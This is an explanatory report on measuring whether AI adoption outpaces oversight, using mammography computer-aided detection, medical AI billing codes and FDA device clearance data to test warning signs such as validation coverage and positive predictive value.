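# Leading Indicators That AI Adoption Is Outpacing Its Oversight in Medicine, Finance and Transport

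## What it means for adoption to outpace oversight, and how to test a warning sign

Hospitals, banks, trading firms and carmakers use automated systems for part of their work, and many of these systems use artificial intelligence (AI). Software reads mammograms, warns nurses that a patient may be developing sepsis, buys and sells shares within milliseconds, and steers cars. Most of these uses are subject to some oversight. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may go on sale, banking and securities agencies supervise financial firms, and federal and state agencies regulate vehicles. Insurers and the organisations that run the systems also have some influence over their use.

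Oversight is the ability to test a system, monitor it, and restrict or withdraw it. Adoption outpaces oversight when organisations put systems to use faster than anyone tests and supervises them. People have often discovered this only afterwards, from a crash inquiry or a trading loss. A useful warning sign is one that can be measured and would have shown the gap before the harm. Possible signs are easy to find, such as missing trials, complaints, billing data and insurers' terms, but judging whether any of them works takes a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

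### Indicators, validation and exposure

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is meant to warn of, while a lagging indicator, such as a court verdict, changes only afterward. The same measure can be both, depending on the outcome. An adverse event report to a regulator records that a device malfunctioned or that a patient was hurt while it was in use, without establishing the cause. The report comes too late for that patient, but it may come months before a recall (the correction or removal of a product already in use) and before the same fault injures anyone else. An indicator can therefore be called leading only in relation to a named outcome. It also has to be visible before that outcome. An internal email that surfaces in a lawsuit five years later may explain a failure, but nobody outside the firm could have used it as a warning.

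Validation is evidence, from a trial or a local test, that a system works as claimed in the setting where it is used. A model can do well on its developer's own data and badly on a ward with different patients and record-keeping. Passing one test also doesn't guarantee that a system will keep working. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that testing before release cannot fully anticipate how models will behave in real use. It adds that private companies hold most of the information about what happens afterwards. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a validation still holds.

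Exposure is how much a system is used, measured for example in miles driven, patients seen or orders sent. Headline adoption figures tend to leave it out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. A study made headlines by finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

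### Validation coverage

Validation coverage, the share of systems in use that somebody has validated, is a convenient measure of the gap between adoption and oversight. Suppose the hospitals in one region run 100 AI tools and have tested 60 of them. A few years later they run 400 and have tested 120. The hospitals could truthfully report that testing had doubled, but coverage has halved, from 60% to 30%, because the number of tools quadrupled. The number of untested tools has grown from 40 to 280.

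Coverage falls whenever the number of systems in use grows by a larger factor than the number validated. To stay at 60%, the hospitals would have needed 240 tested tools. Coverage of new tools gives an earlier warning than overall coverage. If all 60 extra tests went to the 300 new tools, the hospitals were testing one in five of them, and somebody could have noticed this in the first months, when overall coverage had barely moved.

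Counting systems gives a tool used on fifty patients a year the same weight as one used on a thousand. If each of the 120 tested tools handles 1,000 patients a year and each of the 280 untested ones handles 50, about 90% of patients meet a tested tool, and the 30% figure greatly understates coverage. If the untested tools are the busier ones, the 30% figure overstates it. Where the data allow, it is better to compute coverage over uses than over systems. Often they do not, because the companies have the usage figures, as described in the Stanford brief.

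Low coverage also does not establish harm, since an untested system may work well and a tested one may fail in a way the test missed. Whether low coverage predicts harm has to be tested with data, as with any other warning sign.

### Scoring a warning sign

Four numbers describe how good a warning sign is. Lead time is the interval between the first visible warning and the harm or the regulator's action. Sensitivity is the share flagged among systems that went wrong. The false alarm rate is the share flagged among systems that did not go wrong. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged systems that go wrong. Regulators and hospitals usually want this last number, because they have to decide what to do about a flagged system.

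People often confuse a warning sign's sensitivity, the share of failing systems it flags, with its positive predictive value, the share of flagged systems that fail. The two can differ widely. Suppose 60 of 1,000 systems eventually fail. This 6% rate is invented, though it is not far from the recall rate of AI medical devices in the United States. If a warning sign flags 70% of the systems that fail and 30% of those that do not, it flags 324 systems, of which 42 fail. Its sensitivity is 70%, but its positive predictive value is 13%.

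| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 282 | 324 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 658 | 676 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The sign flags 324 systems, including 42 of the 60 that fail. That means 13% of flagged systems fail, about twice the base rate of 6%. Among unflagged systems, 2.7% fail.

In general, if *p* is the base rate of failure, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

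positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A low positive predictive value comes mostly from the second term in the denominator, the false alarms. Sound systems normally far outnumber failing ones, so even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If the sign had flagged 5% of the sound systems instead of 30%, it would have raised 47 false alarms against the same 42 true ones, and nearly half of all flags would have been right. Positive predictive value also falls when failures are rarer. If the 60 failures were among 10,000 systems, the original sign would flag 3,024 systems to find the same 42, and its positive predictive value would be 1.4%. Catastrophes are rare, so most alarms from a sign of catastrophe will be false unless the sign is very specific.

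A sign with a value of 13% can justify inspecting the systems it flags, but it can fall well short of justifying a ban. An inspector with time for 324 visits would find about 19 of the failing systems by picking at random and 42 by following the sign. A regulator who withdrew every flagged system would stop those 42 but also remove 282 sound ones, some of which would have been helping patients.

How much notice a warning sign needs to give depends on who has to act on it. An hour is enough for a trading firm that can switch off its own program, but not for an agency that needs months to write a rule. Earlier signs also tend to be vaguer. A missing trial is visible from the day a product goes on sale, but many products that never hurt anyone also lack one. A run of similar injuries is much better evidence, but it appears much later.

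### Three traps

The most common mistake is to read a count as a rate. The number of incidents in a database can rise because exposure grows, because things go wrong more often per unit of exposure, or because people become more likely to report them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws on press reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. If the use of AI also rose by 55% and reporting habits did not change, the systems became no more dangerous. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, a trade-press summary of the same index, also links the growing number of recorded cases to expanding deployment.

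Incident counts also depend on reporting rules. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, distinguish mandatory and voluntary reporting by organisations from citizen reporting by journalists and the public. They found that because American healthcare relied on voluntary reports, some incidents were missing from the data and analysts could not compare the rest. A low count can also mislead. If a fleet of self-driving cars has covered 50,000 miles without a serious crash, that is very little evidence of safety, because human drivers nearly always manage the same.

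Another mistake is to choose cases because they ended badly. Anyone who studies only the 60 failures in the example will find the warning sign in 42 of them and may well conclude that it was obvious. They will miss the 282 sound systems with the same sign, because products that work don't prompt inquiries. Studying failures alone can show a sign's sensitivity but not its false alarm rate, which is needed to calculate its positive predictive value.

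Hindsight makes this worse because the investigator also gets to choose the sign after the failure. Suppose ten signs have nothing to do with failure, or with each other, and each appears in 30% of systems. The chance that a given system shows at least one of them is 97%, so an investigator who checks for all ten will almost always find that something was wrong beforehand. The remedy is to ask the same questions of every case: what could an outsider observe, when, how long before the harm or the regulator's action, and did the same sign appear where nothing went wrong? Accounts of disasters most often skip the last question, which is also the hardest to answer.

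The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Validation coverage, the share of products with a validation study, would be easy to game in this way. If a regulator rewarded firms for higher coverage, they could run small studies at friendly sites, raising coverage without adding to knowledge.

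In the AI Index's survey of business leaders, the share of organisations with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025, while the share that rated their own response to AI incidents as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Firms may have become more honest about themselves or met harder incidents, so these figures do not establish that Goodhart's law is at work. But a policy document is easy to write, and counting policy documents is a poor guide to whether an organisation can handle a failure.

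### Two views of the pace

Commentators disagree about whether AI oversight generally lags behind adoption. Some think deployment is running ahead of governance nearly everywhere. Stanford HAI states in its 2026 index that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". Its evidence includes the fact that almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, while their results on safety and fairness tests are sparse. Developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in a year. In the business survey, organisations averaged 2.3 on a four-point scale of responsible AI maturity, where level 2 means that they are still integrating the basic practices.

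Some of the index's own numbers are more encouraging. That maturity score was up from 2.0 the year before, far fewer firms lacked a policy, and the share of organisations reporting any AI incident stayed at 8%. But among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Oversight is improving, but too slowly according to the index. The index supports the claim of a gap, but its survey of firms' policies and tally of published test results do not measure how many deployed systems anyone has validated.

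Bank supervisors have lately seemed to share the worry. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. This rising scrutiny is a form of oversight catching up.

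The written rules have changed less. In 2026, federal banking agencies left agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, outside their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to go in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026), an opinion piece, reads the regulators as having signalled that the technology changes too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. That is close to an admission that oversight, at least in the form of detailed rules, cannot keep up. Supervisors disagree, however. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants a lighter touch for low-risk uses, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026).

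Narayanan and Kapoor hold the other view. In their 2025 essay they separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from adoption, and argue that human and organisational change limits the speed of adoption. Where safety is at stake, they say that diffusion "is slow". Their evidence is a list of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal or insurance risk. Most of these still run on simple regression models, a decades-old technique. Few use more complex machine learning, and none use transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since it is hard to foresee every condition a complex model will meet, and to regulation such as the FDA's supervision of devices and the EU's AI Act. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in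 high-consequence tasks, but grant that more empirical work would help.

Their list is decent evidence about which methods organisations use for one family of decisions, but it does not cover trading programs or cars. A method's age also doesn't show whether anyone has tested it, because an old regression model can run unvalidated for years. The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* also criticises the argument for "somewhat twisted choices of relative measure" for adoption, and objects that a change can arrive gradually and still be unlike any before it.

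Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a period of much stronger AI. They call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They say institutions need "serious reforms" and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also worry that too much caution can get in the way of progress, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. This is the kind of harm that the 282 false alarms in the worked example could cause.

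The two views are partly compatible, because adoption that takes decades can still outpace oversight that takes longer. But they predict different readings on the indicators. If deployment is running ahead of oversight, validation coverage should be falling in high-stakes uses as well as trivial ones, and regulators should mostly be acting after the harm. If institutions set the pace, growth should be concentrated where errors do little harm, tools for consequential decisions should spend years as pilots before production deployment (routine use on real cases), and validation coverage should hold up where a mistake can kill. Incident counts would rise in either case, but incidents per patient or per mile should stay level or fall if institutions set the pace, and may well rise if deployment is running ahead.

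Narayanan and Kapoor explain slow diffusion partly with an example that is awkward for their argument. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, looked accurate in internal validation but then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. The example shows why caution is sensible, but it also shows that a tool for a life-threatening condition reached patients before anyone outside the company had established how well it worked.

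## Payment codes: mammography software and today's medical AI

American doctors and hospitals bill insurers using standard codes, one for each service. Most codes for medical work belong to a set called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Once software has its own code, researchers can count every billed use. Companies rarely publish how much hospitals use their products, so billing data are one of the few ways outsiders can track adoption and compare it with the dates when the products were tested.

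The longest record of this kind is for software that reads mammograms. It begins in 1998, well before the current wave of medical AI, and its outcome is now in little doubt.

### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2017

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and marks spots that could be cancer. The radiologist then decides whether each spot needs a closer look. The FDA approved the first product in 1998 based on promising results on test sets of mammograms. In 2001, radiologists were still using CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms.

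In 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began paying extra for readings with the software. CMS runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. By 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, trace this history, and in their own data, from a group of regional registries, the share reached 83% in 2012. (The registries include younger women, so the gap between 74% and 83% is only a rough guide to growth after 2008.)

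Medicare's payment is the most obvious explanation for the rise in CAD use, since the software had already been on sale for three years without attracting many users. Clinics were also moving from film to digital images in those years, which probably contributed because digital images make CAD much easier to run.

A study published in 2007 covered 43 ordinary clinics in three states from 1998 through 2002. It used 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, matched against cancer registries to identify who was diagnosed with cancer within a year. Seven of the clinics started using CAD during that period. At those seven, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Radiologists called back 13.2 of every 100 women for more tests after the change, up from 10.1 before it. Biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number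 of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000, a difference well within chance.

Before the seven facilities adopted CAD, their specificity was one percentage point higher than that of the 36 that never did. Afterwards it was two points lower, although their patients and radiologists had hardly changed. CAD is therefore the most likely cause of the reversal.

Defenders of the software could still point to the study's limits. It included only 31,186 mammograms read with CAD, and only 156 of those belonged to women with cancer, so its estimate of sensitivity (the share of cancers the radiologist catches) was too rough to rule out a gain. Sensitivity had risen from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the margin of error on the second figure ran from 77% to 89%. All seven facilities used the same company's product, for 18 months on average, and perhaps radiologists needed longer to learn to work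 with it. Clinics were also starting to replace film with digital images, to which the results might not apply.

Lehman and colleagues designed their 2015 study to meet most of these objections. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change these results, so slow learning does not explain the lack of benefit.

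In their most worrying result, 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis, but there is a plausible mechanism. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to flag a visible lesion when the software had left it unmarked.

The 2015 comparison has weaknesses too. It did not randomly assign women to one method or the other, and the two groups differed: 83% of the mammograms read with CAD came from non-Hispanic white women, against 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for age, race, time since the last mammogram, year and registry, but adjustment can miss other differences. They did not adjust for breast density, which their data lacked for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD. The study also did not reproduce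 the extra false alarms of the 2007 study. Callback rates were 8.7 per 100 with CAD and 9.1 without, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks. By then the main cost of the software may have been financial, at more than $400 million a year.

The early tests were misleading because they measured whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms, whereas a radiologist in a clinic has to pick out the few useful marks from many false ones. Lehman and colleagues estimate that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic assumption, it would help find about one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. Radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. The same software looks far more useful on a laboratory set with many cancers because its marks have a higher positive predictive value, meaning they are much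 more likely to be right.

| Year | Event | Years from first Medicare payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FDA approves the first CAD product | −4 |
| 2001 | Radiologists use CAD on under 5% of screening mammograms | −1 |
| 2002 | Medicare begins paying extra | 0 |
| 2007 | Study of 43 facilities finds more false alarms and no clear gain | 5 |
| 2008 | Use reaches 74% among Medicare patients | 6 |
| 2012 | Use reaches 83% in the registries | 10 |
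| 2015 | Study of 625,000 digital mammograms finds no gain | 13 |
| 2017 | Medicare ends the separate payment | 15 |

The software reached mass use about six years after the first payment, but decisive evidence took thirteen years. If spending stayed near $400 million a year from mass use in 2008 to decisive evidence in 2015, it totaled about $2.8 billion. Use kept rising for at least five years after the 2007 results came out.

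Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017 and included it in the price of the mammogram, so a clinic now receives the same amount whether or not it runs the software. Coding bodies often merge services that doctors nearly always bill together, and that may explain the change better than the 2015 results do.

Newer mammography AI should be judged separately from CAD. Today's programs learn from very large collections of mammograms, and researchers have tested some of them in the kind of trial that CAD never had before Medicare paid for it. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a process in which software sorted mammograms by risk, with one radiologist reading most of them and two reading the riskiest. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. False alarms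 were almost equal, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Results from early 2026 cover the cancers that surfaced between screenings, which screening programmes most aim to prevent. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, which met the researchers' goal of showing that the software was no worse. In Germany, the PRAIM study of more than 460,000 women also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 against 5.7, though there the radiologists chose for themselves when to use it.

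This is far better evidence than CAD had, but it comes from countries where two radiologists read every mammogram, and American clinics normally use one. It also covers particular products, so a clinic in Ohio that buys a different program can't treat the Swedish result as validation of that program.

### Temporary codes, permanent codes

A company or medical society that wants a code applies to the CPT Editorial Panel, which the AMA convenes. Most AI services start with a Category III code, which is temporary, ends in the letter T and is meant for emerging services. According to AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*, these codes exist to collect data on use, clinical effect and outcomes. The panel reviews a Category III code after five years, and one that doesn't qualify for permanent status can lapse.

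Permanent codes are in Category I, which has a higher bar. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, a service needs documentation of its safety and effectiveness in peer-reviewed journals. Widespread use also counts in its favour. That is reasonable, since a service that hardly any doctor provides doesn't need a permanent code, but it makes adoption part of the argument for permanence. CAD was used widely enough in 2008 to pass that part of the test easily.

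The claims filed under a temporary code are also limited evidence of whether the software works. They record what a clinic billed for, including later services, but rarely show whether the software was right. Both mammography studies had to link mammograms to cancer registries to find that out. A company could collect hundreds of thousands of claims over its five years without learning anything more about its product's accuracy.

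So a new code can mean either that researchers are gathering evidence before much money is spent, which is the official purpose of Category III, or that the spending has come before the evidence. The AMA points out that a code doesn't imply endorsement or guarantee payment, and insurers do refuse claims. But they can pay for a service with a temporary code, and several have.

The clearest example is a program that builds a three-dimensional model of the coronary arteries from a CT heart scan and calculates how well blood flows through them. This may let some patients avoid having a catheter threaded into the heart. The program received temporary payment codes in 2018. In November 2021, while the codes were still temporary, CMS set a national price of $930.34 for using it in a doctor's office. It now has a permanent code.

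Software that measures plaque in the same arteries had temporary codes and no national Medicare price, but in late 2022 the insurer Anthem paid a median of $371.55 for it in California and New York. The software's new permanent code carries a base hospital payment of $950.50 for 2026, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). Anthem also paid a median of $692.91 for a liver-scan analysis with a temporary code. For comparison, Medicare's 2021 rate for an AI eye exam with a permanent code was $45.36.

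These prices show that an observer can't tell from a code's category how good the evidence for the software is, though they don't show that the heart and liver programs lack good evidence. It is more useful to compare when insurers began to pay with when somebody first tested the software properly in the kind of clinic that uses it.

That AI eye exam is a case where the test came first. Diabetes can damage the retina without the patient noticing, and many people with diabetes skip their annual eye exam. The program now called LumineticsCore uses photographs of the back of the eye to decide, without a doctor, whether the patient needs to see a specialist. Its developers tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, the setting where they meant to sell it, and set the pass marks in advance. The software caught 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91%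 of those without it.

The FDA authorised the program in 2018. Its billing code, 92229, took effect in January 2021 and was permanent from the start. The trial came about three years before the code, whereas the decisive study of CAD came thirteen years after payment began. The trial compared the software with expert readings of the same eyes, and did not measure whether using it saved anyone's sight. Still, it showed whether the program's decisions were right in a primary care clinic, which matters most for a program that works without a doctor.

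Medicare's price for the eye exam also shows that insurers' money now goes towards buying and running software instead of paying for a person's judgement. Medicare builds prices out of units for the physician's work and units for the practice's expenses. It assigns code 92229 zero units of physician work and 1.34 units of expense, compared with 0.53 units of expense for the closest code without AI.

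### What the claims show

Two research teams have counted how often doctors bill for AI. One searched 16 billion American insurance claims, filed from 2015 to mid-2023, for codes that exist specifically for AI. It found codes for 16 procedures, at a time when the FDA had authorised more than 500 medical AI devices. The heart-scan analysis had about 67,000 claims, the retinal exam about 15,000, plaque analysis about 4,500 and the liver scan about 2,400. None of the other 12 had more than 1,000, and two had none.

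Most of those codes were barely a year old, which partly explains the small numbers. The team also found that AI use was concentrated in wealthier places. About 32% of the postal areas with AI claims had median household incomes above $100,000, compared with 17% of areas in a random sample of other claims.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, studied a different database, covering about 16 million privately insured adults. They counted 335 uses of AI software in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023, a 21-fold increase, or about 83% a year. The heart-scan analysis made up 75% of all uses over the six years, and other AI services were rarely used.

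The number of AI codes also grew over this period, so some of the rise in uses must come from services that, before 2021 or 2023, had no code or did not yet exist. But the heart-scan analysis, which accounts for three quarters of the total, had its codes from the start of 2018, so most of the growth is probably real.

Going by the claims alone, medical AI was growing very fast from almost nothing. Over six years, 8,272 patients received any of these AI services, about one in 1,900, whereas CAD was used for most American women who had a screening mammogram. These figures don't settle the argument about the pace of AI adoption. The low level of use is consistent with slow diffusion, but CAD use was also below 5% the year before Medicare started paying for it, so adoption could still run ahead of oversight.

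Zhang and colleagues also found that 44% of the patients who received AI services were in preferred provider plans, which let patients see most doctors without a referral, and 32% were in high-deductible plans. Health maintenance organisations, which control referrals more tightly, accounted for 12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tighter controls hold down use. If so, insurers are providing some of the oversight. However, the study does not report how many people belonged to each type of plan, so some of the difference may reflect enrolment.

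Neither team measured whether the software helped patients, and Zhang and colleagues say their data can't link AI use to patients' outcomes. The claims data also leave out AI built into scanners and other hardware, and AI that hospitals run through their electronic record systems.

### The rules for 2027

The number of codes has grown quickly since those studies. The set had one code classified as AI in 2021, when the AMA's panel first took up a classification of AI services. The AMA has announced ten new AI-related codes for 2027, bringing the total to 43. The panel's revised classification takes effect on January 1, 2027.

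The classification sorts software by what its output does for the doctor. Assistive software supplies relevant data that a physician has to interpret, such as a risk score from an electrocardiogram. Augmentative software produces a new clinical measurement, such as the estimate of blood flow from a heart scan. Autonomous software produces its own conclusion, as the retinal exam does. The revision distinguishes more clearly between assistive and augmentative software and defines "clinically meaningful" output.

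According to the law firm Shumaker's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*, applicants for augmentative and autonomous codes must document that the output is clinically meaningful, but applicants for assistive codes need not. Mammography CAD, the software that failed, marked spots and left the judgement to the radiologist, so it would most naturally count as assistive and be exempt from this requirement. Assistive services must still meet the general standard for a permanent code, so the exemption matters most for temporary codes.

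The requirement is lighter because a physician checks the output. The mammography results give reason to doubt how much this check protects patients. Radiologists checked every CAD mark, but in the 2007 study they still sent more healthy women for biopsies. In the 2015 subgroup, they may have missed cancers they would have caught without CAD.

The AMA has also proposed a billing framework called "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses". Hospitals could use it to bill when an algorithm interprets an image, laboratory results or a heart rhythm without a physician taking part at that point. Shumaker reports that the coding panel was receiving a growing number of applications for services that depend entirely on an algorithm, and set up a committee to standardise them. The AMA was still considering comments in the summer of 2026.

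Nursing organisations strongly oppose the proposal. American hospitals include nurses' work in the price of the room, so it never appears as a separate charge. An analysis of one hospital with more than 1,000 beds found 158,475 items on its price list and no charge for inpatient nursing. Rebecca Love, who founded the Commission for Nurse Reimbursement, argues that money will follow whatever is visible on the bill, and that nurses will be seen as a cost and algorithms as a source of revenue. Opponents add that hospitals always said billing separately for nurses' work was too complicated, yet the AMA has now done it for software.

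This dispute about pay matters for oversight because nurses do much of the daily supervision of clinical AI. They respond to the alerts, carry out the recommendations and watch what happens to the patient. A hospital that earns money each time an algorithm runs, and nothing extra for the person who notices when it is wrong, has a reason to buy more algorithms but no matching reason to supervise them. Whether hospitals would act on that incentive is unknown, although mammography clinics responded to a much smaller one.

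Billing is also separate from safety regulation. As Shumaker explains, a tool could qualify for one of the proposed codes and still need FDA clearance to be sold lawfully, and an FDA-cleared tool may never qualify for payment. The usual route to market, 510(k) clearance, generally does not require a new trial either, so a product can have both a code and clearance without a new trial.

On July 2, 2026, CMS also proposed changes to what Medicare pays hospitals for outpatient care, which it expected to affect about 3,500 hospitals (*Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)*, 2026). The proposal would create a category called "Software as a Medical Service" for programs that support clinical decisions by analysing data. Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, sets out the details. CMS would put 36 codes in the category. It would move 21 of them from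 payment groups they share with ordinary procedures to groups for new technology, at about their existing rates. Ten more codes, for software that analyses laboratory results, would move from the laboratory price list. A new label, O1, would let the agency track software claims separately.

CMS is creating a separate category because its method of setting prices doesn't suit software. Medicare normally works out what a service costs in staff time, equipment and supplies. Software costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to run again, and hospitals may buy it by subscription, by licence or for a fee per use. Fees per use particularly worry the agency, because if Medicare also pays the hospital for each analysis, the vendor and the hospital both gain from running more of them at taxpayers' expense. CMS asked whether it should pay less when several software services appear on the same claim.

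*The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, calls the arrangement a "structured holding pen" until the agency settles on a permanent method, which seems fair. In Auble's account, neither the new category nor the interim rates depend on a program's trial results, so software tested in a randomised trial would carry the same label as software backed by a handful of laboratory tests.

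CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 3. Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reported that the rule moderated but largely kept the changes hospitals had most opposed. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reported that Medicare recognised software as a medical service for payment purposes in a November rule, and that officials were still working out what some AI services are worth and asking industry for advice. So the category survived, but Bettelheim does not say whether all 36 codes and the O1 label did.

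A separate, more ambitious CMS roadmap, also from November, proposes paying for AI in chronic disease care, prevention and screening according to patients' results. It sets a standard of "better than today" for safety and effectiveness, and would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy as evidence accumulates. CMS already has a similar pilot, the ACCESS model, under which companies that use technology to help treat chronic conditions receive full payment only if patients reach measurable goals.

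Payment by results would in principle have caught the problem with CAD, because CAD did not improve results. In practice, no single clinic could have measured this, because the outcome in cancer screening is a missed cancer, which may not surface for a year or more and affects fewer than one woman in 1,000 screened. Payment by results works much better for blood pressure or blood sugar, which a clinic can check in weeks. Screening software would still need large studies, and someone would have to pay for them before the software became routine.

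### How far a code can serve as a warning

For mammography, the warning sign was Medicare's decision to pay for the software before any large test in ordinary clinics. Anyone could have seen this in 2002, because Medicare publishes what it pays for and the studies were public. False alarms increased as soon as a clinic started using the software, so no sign based on payment could have prevented all of them. But this sign appeared about six years before the software became routine and fifteen years before Medicare ended the separate payment. Within a few years, Medicare also had a suitable tool, "coverage with evidence development", under which it pays for a service only for patients in an approved study. Applying it to the software in the mid-2000s could have produced the 2015 findings much sooner.

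The same sign is harder to judge where nothing is known to have gone wrong. A steep rise in claims after a new code appears would flag the retinal exam, which was supported by a good trial, so that version gives at least one false alarm. Payment before a proper test in ordinary clinics is more specific and would not flag the retinal exam. Whether it flags the heart-scan analysis depends on which studies one accepts as a proper test, and nobody has followed the patients in the claims data to see how they fared. One clear failure, one clear success and one undecided case are too few to estimate positive predictive value.

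Codes have been a better predictor of how much doctors will use a service, though a code alone isn't enough. By mid-2023 only two of the 16 billable AI procedures had more than 10,000 claims. A service seems to need both a code and a price that covers the clinic's costs. CAD was little used until Medicare paid extra for it, and Medicare paid more than $900 for the heart-scan analysis, the most used AI service in both claims studies. An official who wants to know which medical AI will spread next could check the list of services about to receive a national price. The plaque analysis would be an obvious candidate.

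The forecast covers only billed software, and much medical AI is not billed. Bettelheim cites the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, which found that hospitals have put administrative AI first because it pays off more reliably than clinical tools. Administrative AI has no payment code, and neither do the sepsis alerts that hospitals run inside their record systems or most FDA-authorised devices. Claims data would not show the use of any of these, however widespread.

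Since 2017 the standard codes for a mammogram have included computer-aided detection "when performed", so a clinic that runs modern AI on every image generally files the same claim as a clinic that runs none. Researchers counting medical AI use in claims left mammography out because they could not separate the new programs from the old ones. Mammography software has the best randomised evidence and the worst history, and its use is now among the hardest to track through billing records.

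## AI medical devices: do missing trials and injury reports predict recalls?

The FDA publishes records on nearly all the AI medical devices it authorises. These include summaries of the evidence behind most of its decisions, a database of reported malfunctions and injuries, and a database of recalls. Researchers have linked these records to test whether makers more often recall devices that went on sale without a clinical study or that had injury reports. This tests a warning sign better than a single case such as mammography CAD, because it also includes the hundreds of devices that were not recalled.

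### Clearance, adverse event reports and recalls

Device makers have three main routes to the American market. Premarket approval, the strictest, covers devices that could kill or badly injure a patient, and it usually requires clinical trials. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, which the maker must show to be safe and effective in their own right. For 510(k) clearance, the maker only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, which the FDA calls the predicate. Of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2023, 668 had come through 510(k).

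The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so a whole line of products can go on sale without anyone testing any of them on patients. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to a device without AI.

Many makers run clinical studies anyway. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. For 505 of them (56%), the public documents reported a clinical performance study. For 218 there was none, and for 180 the documents were unclear. But such a study can be as simple as running the software on old scans from a hospital archive.

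Coverage looks much lower under a stricter standard. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, found that the share of FDA summaries describing a prospective test, one that collects new data according to a plan, has stayed at around 10% since 1995, while the share mentioning tests at more than one site rose from about 20% to over 50%. HealthDay (2026) reported on an August study that linked only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices to a registered prospective trial and found that only three had been evaluated for their effect on patients. Validation coverage for American medical AI is therefore 56%, 10%, 2.5% or 0.2%, depending on what counts as validation.

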